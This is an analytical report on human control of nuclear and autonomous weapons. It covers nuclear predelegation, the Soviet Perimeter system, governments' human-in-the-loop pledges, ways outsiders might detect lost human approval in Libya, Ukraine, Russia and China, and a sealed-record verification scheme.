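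The delegation moved the decision to an earlier moment and to more people, without handing any of it to a machine. Presidents were willing to allow "almost automatic" nuclear use against incoming bombers, but the National Security Archive also finds that they tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere and saw the instructions partly as a way to reduce the danger of all-out nuclear war. Advance delegation is therefore an ambiguous sign, because it can help carry out civilian leaders' intentions after a surprise attack but also increases the number of officers who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

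Documentary proof became public in March 1998, about 38 years after the 1959 approval. Researchers had requested Eisenhower's instructions in 1993, and a government appeals panel released them in April 2001. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, an order that put the instructions into effect, is still partly censored. In one sentence, the text removed is what the commander may do once a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred.

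Outsiders could have seen hints much earlier. American war plans called for thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). From the late 1950s, the Army kept some of them at missile sites near American cities. A bomber at 900 km/h covers 150 km in ten minutes, so outsiders might have doubted that each battery would wait for the president. This reasoning would have worked for air defence but revealed little about authority to retaliate overseas.

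A second hint appeared in 1990, when a government history series printed a 1956 policy paper. The paper says, "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President", as reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *Basic National Security Policy*. This shows that officials had provided for delegating authority in advance, but not that anyone had received it. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of the arrangement still existed, and the White House declined to comment.

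### Perimeter

The Soviet Union feared the same kind of attack and built a system to survive it, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". The system would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, rockets would take off and, while in flight, radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) later explained that the Soviets had been exercising Perimeter. By most accounts, the first rocket had sent the order to launch the second, and the system entered service early in 1985. US intelligence therefore saw the rockets before the system was operational, but the public did not learn their purpose until about eight years after it entered service.

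Even then the claim was hard to assess. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists thought Blair's account unlikely but not impossible. In 2009, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* still treated a magazine article as the public unveiling of Perimeter.

Experts still differ on the human role in the system. Blair wrote in 1993 that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead, with nobody in the loop. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says instead that it would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official. That would keep a person in the loop, though one who may have lost contact with every superior and has only the machine's evidence. A test with two missiles can't show which account is right, because a launch looks the same from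 a satellite whether or not an officer in a bunker approved it.

The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter, although a retaliation system cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. This suggests that Perimeter also had another purpose. It may have reassured Soviet leaders that they could wait to launch, since retaliation would follow even if they died.

Governments may be more open about future systems. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make an otherwise unbelievable threat credible, for instance if Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons against any country that came to Estonia's aid. They tested that scenario on British members of parliament and the public, and concluded that the danger deserves serious attention. If they are right, some governments will have a reason to advertise automated launch systems, including systems they don't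 have. Public announcements are therefore an unreliable sign of automated launch, and Perimeter went into service without one.

### What the pledges cover

Governments now make public promises about human control of nuclear weapons, which the Arms Control Association collects in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Comparing the promises clause by clause shows that they cover different parts of the chain from warning to launch.

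| Text | The decision | Information behind it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | Treated as a human decision | Human control of critical actions | Human control of critical actions |
| US and China, November 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Treated as the president's | Not mentioned | "Positive human actions" |
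| US national report, May 2026 | Treated as the president's | A human in the loop | A human in the loop |
| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | No AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The statement by President Biden and President Xi is the narrowest of the international texts, since it mentions only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two rivals had to agree on it, and it was China's first such commitment with the United States. It was not an American retreat from the wider 2022 promise, which the United States repeated in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

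That report changed a few words. In October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In the 2026 text, the Trump administration promises one "in all cases" for informing and executing them, and doesn't mention actions. The new version could be stricter, because officials can no longer exclude an action by calling it uncritical. It could also be looser, because one person somewhere in the warning process might satisfy it, whereas the old text seemed to require one at every critical step. Nothing public shows which reading the drafters intended.

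The American law on AI and nuclear weapons is weaker than its supporters' headlines suggest. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) states a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the provision's title as a "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion rather than a command. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning.

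The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go further and prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association reports that the draft omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Her bill, in the text printed by the U.S. Senate (2026), also classes uses of AI in nuclear command and communications as high-consequence, which would cover much more than the final decision. The committee's draft stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed, 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

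Other nuclear powers have used broader but vaguer language. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility". An unofficial translation of Russia's 2026 report gives human judgement a "decisive role", although Russia had earlier opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Britain's 2022 strategy promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which openly leaves room for such use.

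The September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi added little on this subject. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that the Chinese account said AI "must be kept under human control", while the American one announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Neither includes any means of verification. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed what it means. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese scholar, wants a shared definition so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of automation.

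### A human decision on a machine's warning

Two countries could both keep a promise that only a person will order a nuclear launch, yet give software very different roles in the decision. In the first, the warning team sees the satellite and radar data separately, rates its confidence and tells the president what it doubts. In the second, software merges the data, reports a 97% chance of attack and ranks the possible responses, and the president picks the top one. The second country might even satisfy the 2022 text, which covers information, if an officer has to press a button marked "concur" before the estimate goes to the president.

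Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that giving AI authority over the weapons may be less dangerous than letting it shape "what commanders believe to be true". He adds that much of this influence could come from conventional surveillance and planning systems, which no promise about nuclear command clearly covers. An intelligence tool that reports Russian mobile missiles leaving their garages could frighten a president before minute 0 of Blair's timetable.

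Some work of that kind is apparently under way. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and officials' statements that the military is putting AI into systems meant to predict nuclear launches and identify what it could disable to prevent them. This work appears to be at an early stage. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, although efforts continue on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that integration has started without adequate safeguards. These accounts are compatible, since even a low-priority project can advance before adequate safeguards are in place. None of them shows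 software replacing the judgement of the warning teams.

Governments could narrow the gap without revealing how their software works. They could promise that no automated rating will reach a leader until a named officer has judged it, that satellite and radar readings will stay separate until then, and that an unanswered alert will never count as a confirmed one. Outsiders couldn't verify those promises either, but they could see if a government changed the wording.

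## Which signs can be detected from outside

Outsiders can read a promise that an officer will judge every nuclear warning, but they can't watch the officer do it. Physically inspecting a conventional weapon doesn't solve the problem either, because an attack drone can have the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead whether it waits for an operator's approval or attacks by itself. The difference may be a software setting that can't be seen from the outside.

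Older arms control treaties mostly relied on counting weapons. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, limited tanks and other heavy weapons that inspectors could see. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that counting fails for autonomous weapons because almost any weapon can gain autonomous functions, and nobody can tell from the outside how much it depends on human input. Inspectors could read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that the owner could load a different version soon after they left. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. However, about 40 countries already have armed drones and are unlikely to give them up.

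### What the UN panel could establish in Libya

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target, either flown by an operator or steering itself using machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

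That sentence describes what the weapons could do without a link, but doesn't establish that the link was off during any particular attack, or that nobody had chosen the target beforehand. The word "or" also leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone made a given attack. The panel had much firmer evidence on its main subject, the supply of weapons, and listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's breaches of the embargo. To prove a breach, the panel only had to show that the drone had reached Libya, not who had chosen its targets.

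The press noticed the passage in late May 2021, more than a year after the offensive began. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, but then added "if confirmed" and said it was unclear whether anyone had died. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* said that, according to the UN, a drone may have killed people without anyone being consulted first, but the panel's passage doesn't mention consultation. These articles all relied on the same few sentences, so having several of them added no evidence.

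Even careful readers of the panel's report made mistakes. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the laws of war, reprints an analysis from the technology site The Verge. The analysis is right that the panel never said outright that autonomous drones had killed people. But it takes the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces in general. In the original, the phrase follows a mention of their Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to those.

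Two specialists whom The Verge interviewed disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The manufacturer denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, but the company has a commercial interest in the answer and may not know how each crew set its drones.

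McDonald's reading seems better. The Libyan case shows that a weapon capable of attacking autonomously was present in a war, but it does not show a shift away from human control, because nobody has identified a particular attack that went ahead without human approval. A crew member's testimony or the settings stored in a recovered drone might have settled the question. Film of the attack would not have helped much because, as Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

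### Papers that governments publish or release

Published doctrine can be the quickest source. The Pentagon released the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 when it took effect, so outsiders could immediately read the new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. But the latest public edition of American targeting doctrine is eight years old, and even a current text gives only the rules, which crews might not follow.

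Freedom of information requests can uncover papers officials never meant to publish, such as the British slides that describe targeting as "autonomous by default". British public bodies normally have 20 working days to answer, but sensitive papers can take far longer. The request for Eisenhower's nuclear instructions took about eight years. Officials can also refuse on security grounds, and a request works best when the requester already suspects that a particular document exists.

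Governments usually publish budgets and tenders before they field a weapon. The American ATLAS notice of 2019 let outsiders ask about the gunner's role in armoured vehicles long before any crew could have received the system. Outsiders can't learn from a notice whether the army bought what it described, or which settings it accepted.

Manuals and training courses are closer to what crews do. For instance, outsiders know what a sailor does in each of Phalanx's modes from US Navy training material. Such material often becomes public years after the weapon enters service, if at all. It lists the modes available to a crew but doesn't record which one a captain chose on a given day.

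### Accidents, satellites and witnesses

Accident inquiries are the best evidence of how crews used a weapon, because investigators can question the crew and read the logs. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown described the habits of Patriot crews more plainly than a manual would have, but its findings took about a year to appear. The US Navy released a censored version of its Vincennes inquiry within seven weeks, while the Pentagon was still withholding its Minab report more than seven months after the strike.

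Inquiries can't show how often the same setting did no harm. Whether an inquiry happens also depends on who died. The Patriot victims were British and American aircrew, so their governments had reason to investigate. A force whose software wrongly attacks enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender may never open an inquiry, and the only witnesses may be dead.

Satellite images are good for finding large equipment. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya used them to identify six Turkish Hawk air-defence missile systems in January 2020. Analysts can receive an image within hours or days, but the people being watched can adapt. At Libyan ports, crews worked at night or stopped unloading cargo during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites passed over in daylight. A picture of a Hawk battery also doesn't show its operating mode, just as tracking the Perimeter test didn't show what role humans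 played in that system.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) are more hopeful about detecting whole programmes. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, they argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a government would find hard to hide. Test flights would probably be hard to hide, but an observer might not be able to tell whether 50 drones were attacking targets by themselves or were controlled by operators in a nearby building.

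Leaks and interviews can reveal what people did in a headquarters, which almost no other source can. About six months after the war in Gaza began, Israeli officers described 20-second reviews of Lavender's suggestions. But an anonymous officer knows what happened on his own shift and perhaps in his unit, and outsiders can seldom tell how typical that was. People who object to a practice are also more likely to talk about it than people who consider it normal.

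### Chips in recovered Russian drones

The war in Ukraine has given observers a steady supply of enemy drones that crashed or failed to explode, a source they rarely had before. Engineers can open the drones and identify the parts.

In December 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small commercial computer that can run image-recognition software on board. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a newer drone, the V2U, with a more powerful Nvidia Jetson Orin processor inside a Chinese minicomputer. The agency said that the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself, and that it probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, which helps when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

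A processor like the one in the Lancet drone can navigate from the camera, clean up the video for the operator, stay locked on a truck the operator has marked, or search for a truck that no operator has marked. Only the last of these removes human approval of the target. Operators have also watched the Lancet's video and picked its targets themselves, so the processor's presence is weak evidence that nobody approved an attack.

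Other parts of the wreck may reveal more. If a drone has a camera and a processor but no radio receiver, nobody can approve or stop its attack after launch, although an operator may have marked the target beforehand. Intact storage would be the most useful find. Recognition software with labels such as "tank" and "truck" would show which objects the drone could look for, and a mission file might show the area it was to search and whether it had to wait for confirmation. A log might record when it last received a signal from an operator. But an impact can destroy the storage, the designers can encrypt it, and one mission file covers only one flight.

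Engineers usually need weeks or months to take apart a new drone model and publish what they find. Their sample is skewed towards drones that failed, and those that failed because of jamming may be the ones that depended most on a radio link. One of Ukraine's reasons for publicising the parts is to stop Western chips from reaching Russia. That gives it little reason to report a processor that wasn't there, but it may make Ukraine readier to describe a drone's abilities in alarming terms than to report that its software worked badly.

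### What Chinese tenders reveal

China publishes little about how its forces approve attacks, so researchers have turned to what its military tries to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick out AI-related requests from a larger collection, then translated them with a language model. They read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

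The requests included software to support decisions about targeting, combine intelligence from several sources and find American ships and submarines. One asked for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Those figures don't show how many people would share the work or whether any of them would approve attacks, which is what matters for human control. Most projects were small and often had to finish within three to six months, which suggests they were more likely experiments than weapons ready for service.

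Probasco and colleagues report that their collection contains no classified documents and that they found no requests for major weapons systems. They also excluded most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to analyse separately, so the study leaves out much of the equipment most likely to fire by itself. They did not count requests by military task because many notices were too vague or covered several tasks. The notices are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite them because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check the quotations.

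The study is also limited as a warning because it came out 14 months after the last requests and more than three years after the first. A six-month project would have ended long before most readers heard of it. Someone who collected notices every day could learn of projects much sooner and would have copies of any notices that later disappeared.

A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract in 2,857 AI-related award notices covering the same two years. Established defence firms led, but newer vendors and research institutions also played an important role. Award notices are better evidence than requests because someone has agreed to do the work. But an award for target-recognition software doesn't show whether an officer has to confirm its output.

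Other research on the notices has the same limits. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* finds that the PLA is adopting commercial language models. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, found Chinese military demand for Huawei chips in tenders and patents, but could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation, a research group, had seen. The notices are good evidence that the PLA wants faster decisions and more automation, but almost no evidence about whether it has reduced human approval, particularly because outsiders know so little about what approval it required before.

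### Sealed records of each engagement

Since nobody can prove in advance that a drone will wait for approval, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had approved each attack. Their scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the code no longer matches, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme has five steps:

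1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A device on the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be public.
3. The console sends the code and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fires.
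4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the battle.
5. Later, the organisation can ask for the full record of an attack, compute its hash and compare the two codes.

Suppose the console logs a command at 14:03:07 and the weapon fires at 14:03:10. If the codes on the console and the weapon match, this supports the state's claim that a person ordered the attack. If the weapon instead fired at 14:03:05, the command can't have caused the shot. A missing code on the weapon would also be suspicious, although jamming just after the command could explain it.

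The record would show how long the target had been on the screen and what the operator could see, as well as confirming that somebody pressed a button. Outsiders almost never get such evidence about rushed approvals. Gubrud and Altmann also want a much stricter standard than the Pentagon's, under which commanders would need enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Weapons such as Phalanx could keep an automatic mode against incoming missiles, but where people have time to react, the weapon would have to wait for a human decision until firing became necessary for safety.

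Altmann suggests that the organisation investigate some attacks at random and others because they look suspicious, for instance when a force reacts too quickly or a swarm splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Random checks can work well if the records are complete. If 1% of recorded attacks lacked real approval and an examination always revealed it, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 would have a 95% chance. But a state that wanted to cheat would use an unregistered drone with no glass box, so the attack would not appear in the records. The organisation would have to learn of it from witnesses, wreckage or another state's intelligence.

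One-way attack drones are another serious gap, because the glass box explodes with the weapon. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and that the station store both codes. That would preserve some evidence but not a separate copy on the weapon, and it wouldn't work if jamming had cut the link. The Kargu-2 and the Lancet are both one-way attack drones, so the scheme is currently weakest for some of the drones that worry people most. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to work out rules for these drones and study ways of cheating.

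### Who would have to agree, and why some refuse

Governments would have to register their remotely operated weapons, install the boxes, keep the records and admit inspectors. Manufacturers would presumably have to build the boxes into the weapons. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann combine the sealed records with routine inspections of the places where forces develop, test and store these weapons, and with national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any large prohibited programme.

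The objection to inspecting software is that a rival that learned how a drone recognises its targets could learn how to fool it. Sealed records largely meet this concern because the state hands over details only later and only for selected attacks. But even an old recording could reveal a sensor's range or an operator's habits, so some forces would probably still refuse.

Another objection is that new rules are unnecessary. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that at talks in autumn 2021, most states in the UN weapons convention wanted a binding instrument, while a minority held that existing law was sufficient. Sauer names Russia as the most prominent state in that minority. A government that rejects a new obligation has no reason to accept inspections to enforce it. Others doubt that inspections could work. An American commission on AI concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was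 "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for technical means. Altmann warns that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control.

He considers the cost negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. That is more plausible for a Reaper than for a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once. For larger drones, the main obstacle seems to be political will. Without waiting for a treaty, a government could give the codes for its attacks to a trusted intermediary immediately, then show selected records to its own legislature a year later. This would make it much harder to rewrite the record of an attack after an accusation, though it wouldn't prove that the government had deposited a code for every attack.

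### How easily each sign can be hidden

The table lists the six signs and the sources that could reveal them. The delays are rough estimates because they depend heavily on the country.

| Sign | Best outside source | Usual delay | Ease of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode becomes normal | Accident inquiries, crew interviews | Months to years | Very easy, since a setting leaves no outward trace |
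| Operators veto instead of approving | Leaked orders, interviews, logs from wreckage | Months to years | Very easy unless someone talks or a log survives |
| Less time to veto | Missile speeds and radar ranges for air defence, interviews for headquarters | Days for a rough calculation, months for interviews | Hard for the speed of a known missile, easy for review times |
| More weapons per operator | Tenders, budgets, public demonstrations | Often none, since plans come out before fielding | Hard for a large programme, easy for the number of people who approve attacks |
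| Changes of wording | Published texts, information requests | Same day to decades | Easy if the government classifies the text |
| Weaker review | Staffing figures, watchdog reports, notices to legislators | Months to about two years | Hard for large staff cuts in an open state, easy for a single exemption |

The signs easiest to see from outside are mostly those furthest from the decision to fire. A newspaper can report a staff cut or a new drone budget within a day, but a change from requiring operators to approve an attack to only letting them veto it may stay secret until something goes wrong. An observer who adds up the visible signs will therefore give too much weight to paperwork and purchases.

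Independent sources can fill each other's gaps. A tender for a drone that searches without a link to an operator shows what the buyer wanted, a recovered drone shows what the factory delivered, and a crew member can explain how the unit used it. Together they could make a strong case, though none would be enough alone.

### Why open states look worse

Suppose that two countries each relax human control in ten comparable ways every year. In the first, which has a free press, a legislative watchdog and a freedom of information law, outsiders have a 60% chance of learning about each change. In the second, they have a 5% chance. They will find an average of six changes a year in the first country and one every two years in the second. Someone who compared only these counts would wrongly conclude that the first country was relaxing human control twelve times as fast.

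Finding no changes is good evidence that little has changed in the open country, but almost no evidence of that in the closed one. If each change is detected or missed independently, the probability of missing all ten is about 0.01% in the open country and 60% in the closed one.

Countries also differ in what evidence is available to outsiders. Outsiders know a good deal about American rules and budgets, the circuit boards in Russian weapons, Chinese purchase requests, and what some Israeli officers say they did. Ukraine collects the wreckage of Russian weapons, but China hasn't fought a war in which its newest drones could be captured. Ranking these four countries by loss of human control would therefore mostly compare different kinds of signs.

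It is fairer to compare the same kind of document across countries, such as American tenders with Chinese ones, or to compare a country with its own past. Even these comparisons can mislead when a government changes how much it publishes. If a ministry starts publishing its exemptions from weapons review, the public count will jump from zero even if policy hasn't changed. If it later stops, the count will fall back to zero, but an observer should record those years as "unknown".

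Rivals can also misjudge each other because open states publish more than closed ones. A planner in a closed state can read American forecasts about machines that initiate attacks and mistake them for current practice. An American planner who finds no comparable Chinese text may assume that China has gone further in secret. Each could then use the other's supposed lead to justify loosening human control at home. If critics treat every document as proof that open governments are ahead in giving up control, those governments also have reason to publish less, and outsiders would lose some of the few signs they can see early.

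## Which signs came before real shifts

An outside observer who finds a sign still has to work out whether it predicts anything, and in hindsight nearly every sign seems to. After a drone attacks someone without human approval, researchers can usually find an old tender, speech or patent that pointed towards it, but few people look for similar tenders that led nowhere.

### Dating the sign and the shift

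To test a sign, an observer records when outsiders could first see it, which may be years after an official wrote it. She dates the shift by the first attack carried out without the approval the force used to require, then measures the interval between the two dates. Finally, she counts the cases where the sign appeared but no shift followed.

To test whether a sign predicts a shift, analysts also need to count the armies that showed the sign but didn't shift. Suppose 10 of 100 armies eventually stop requiring human approval for each attack, and all 10 had raised their drone budgets beforehand. A study of those 10 alone would find that rising budgets predict a shift perfectly. But if 85 of the other 90 armies also raised their budgets, only 10 of the 95 with rising budgets shifted. That is 10.5%, barely more than the 10% for all armies, so rising budgets would add little to a prediction.

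The observer also needs to set a deadline for the predicted change. Without one, a forecast such as the one in the US Air Force's 2009 flight plan can never count as false, because the change might still come next year. Five years may be longer than necessary for a small drone whose software changes every few weeks, but it is too short for a warship.

### Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented recent case. At the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022, pilots steered small attack drones by hand all the way to the target, watching through the drone's camera. Jamming made this unreliable, since a drone that loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres usually misses. Ukrainian companies responded with small modules that lock on to whatever the pilot marks and steer the drone the rest of the way. Each module consists of a chip and sometimes a camera.

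CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It reports success rates of around 10–20% for manually controlled drones and 70–80% for drones that guide themselves. With self-guidance, crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The distance at which software could recognise a target grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions.

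The success rates are rough. They imply that guidance made a drone 3.5 to 8 times as likely to succeed, whereas CSIS elsewhere gives a factor of three to four. Some of the people interviewed sell the modules, and the forces accepted a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Even a much smaller gain would explain why crews wanted the software.

The Vietnamese article *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (VTC News) describes such an attack in 2025. A Russian drone crew seemed to be sheltering in abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third crew used a Bumblebee, a drone with onboard guidance. The navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, then the pilot locked on and handed control to the software. The link failed near the ground, but the drone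 still hit the wall. According to the manufacturer, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring.

The Borysivka attack was not a real shift, because two people had confirmed the target. The pilot still chose the target, but nobody could call off the attack once the link failed. For a drone flying at 20 metres per second, the increase in range from 300 metres to 2 km lengthened the time when nobody could call off the attack from up to 15 seconds to up to 100.

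A growing number of Ukrainian drones can finish an attack on their own after losing their signal, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian article based on interviews by Business Insider. It also describes a June 2025 raid in which Ukraine smuggled drones by truck to places near Russian airbases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that drones which lost their signal followed a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. The public account doesn't make clear whether planners assigned each drone a particular bomber, and so approved that attack, or assigned only an airfield and a type of aircraft, leaving the software to choose which bomber to hit.

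### Claims that the drone chose

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, that ten drones near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar cut their own radio links around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers in what their makers called "Terminator mode", and killed some without anyone approving the attacks. The claim became public about two years later, on 10 June 2026, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* appears to mention the same episode and notes that the drones were reportedly pre-programmed, which raises doubts about whether they selected their own targets.

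If Kokhanovskyy is right, even a well-connected researcher missed the shift. Kateryna Bondar, who had advised the Ukrainian government on defence, concluded in the CSIS study that engagement decisions remained "squarely in the human domain". She repeated in an interview that "killer robots" were not on the battlefield yet (Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). The test allegedly took place about nine months before her study appeared.

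Ukraine's official position would not have given any warning either. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine fields no weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Yet Dnes.bg reports that the defence ministry promotes a drone called LITAVR, saying its automatic guidance "identifies the target" and steers the drone into it. Either the prohibition is narrower than it seems or nobody enforces it. McAuliffe adds that Mykhailo Fedorov, by then no longer defence minister, said Ukraine had used a drone capable of choosing targets without a pilot in strikes on Crimea, though not in large numbers. That is closer to official confirmation than anything about Chasiv Yar, but as in Libya, "capable of" does not establish that the drone chose its own targets in those strikes.

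Accounts from 2026 disagree partly because people use "operator" to mean different things. Semafor reported in June that Ukraine's AI-guided drones could increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cut off human control. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that the operator "will still be needed". In his example, the operator only guides the drone to an area, where it begins "searching for and identifying" the target by itself. He sees the operator's role as an argument against full autonomy, but by the definition used here, nobody has approved the individual target.

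The evidence on the Russian side comes more from the drones' hardware. Russia fielded the V2U drone in early 2025, and McAuliffe reports that variants from late that year had no hardware for outside communication. Ukrainian air defences also intercepted a drone called the MS001 with the same kind of processor, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. By 4 July 2026 a Ukrainian defence adviser had described a version of Russia's Molniya attack drone that carried a camera and a flight computer but no antenna or video link. It flew between programmed points and then searched for a target. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that Russia had apparently used it widely in the Zaporizhzhia region.

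On 6 July, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, relaying The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone to that station. Software trained to recognise propane tanks then picked the final target, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the target. Investigators who examined this series of drones found no control antennas, but they did find unencrypted data, including pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the software should attack.

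That is much stronger evidence than a processor alone, though it all comes from Ukraine or from experts examining wreckage there. The strike may not be the clearest shift, however. If operators chose the petrol station, a person approved an attack on it and the software only chose where to hit. International Business Times reports instead that operators sent the drone to the general area, which would leave more of the choice to software. The Molniya that searches after its last programmed point fits the definition of a shift better, but it received much less attention because no named victims were linked to it.

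### Which steps removed approval

| Step | Earliest date reported | Who chooses the target | Does it remove approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to impact | 2022 | Pilot | No |
| Software finishes an attack on a marked target | In Ukraine's purchases by 2024, in daily use in 2025 | Pilot | No, but nobody can stop it if the link fails |
| Drone follows a route and detects an aircraft at an airbase | June 2025 | Planners, perhaps only by type | Possibly |
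| Drone searches an area without a link | Mid-2024 (Ukraine, claimed), early 2025 (Russia) | Software | Yes, if the accounts are right |

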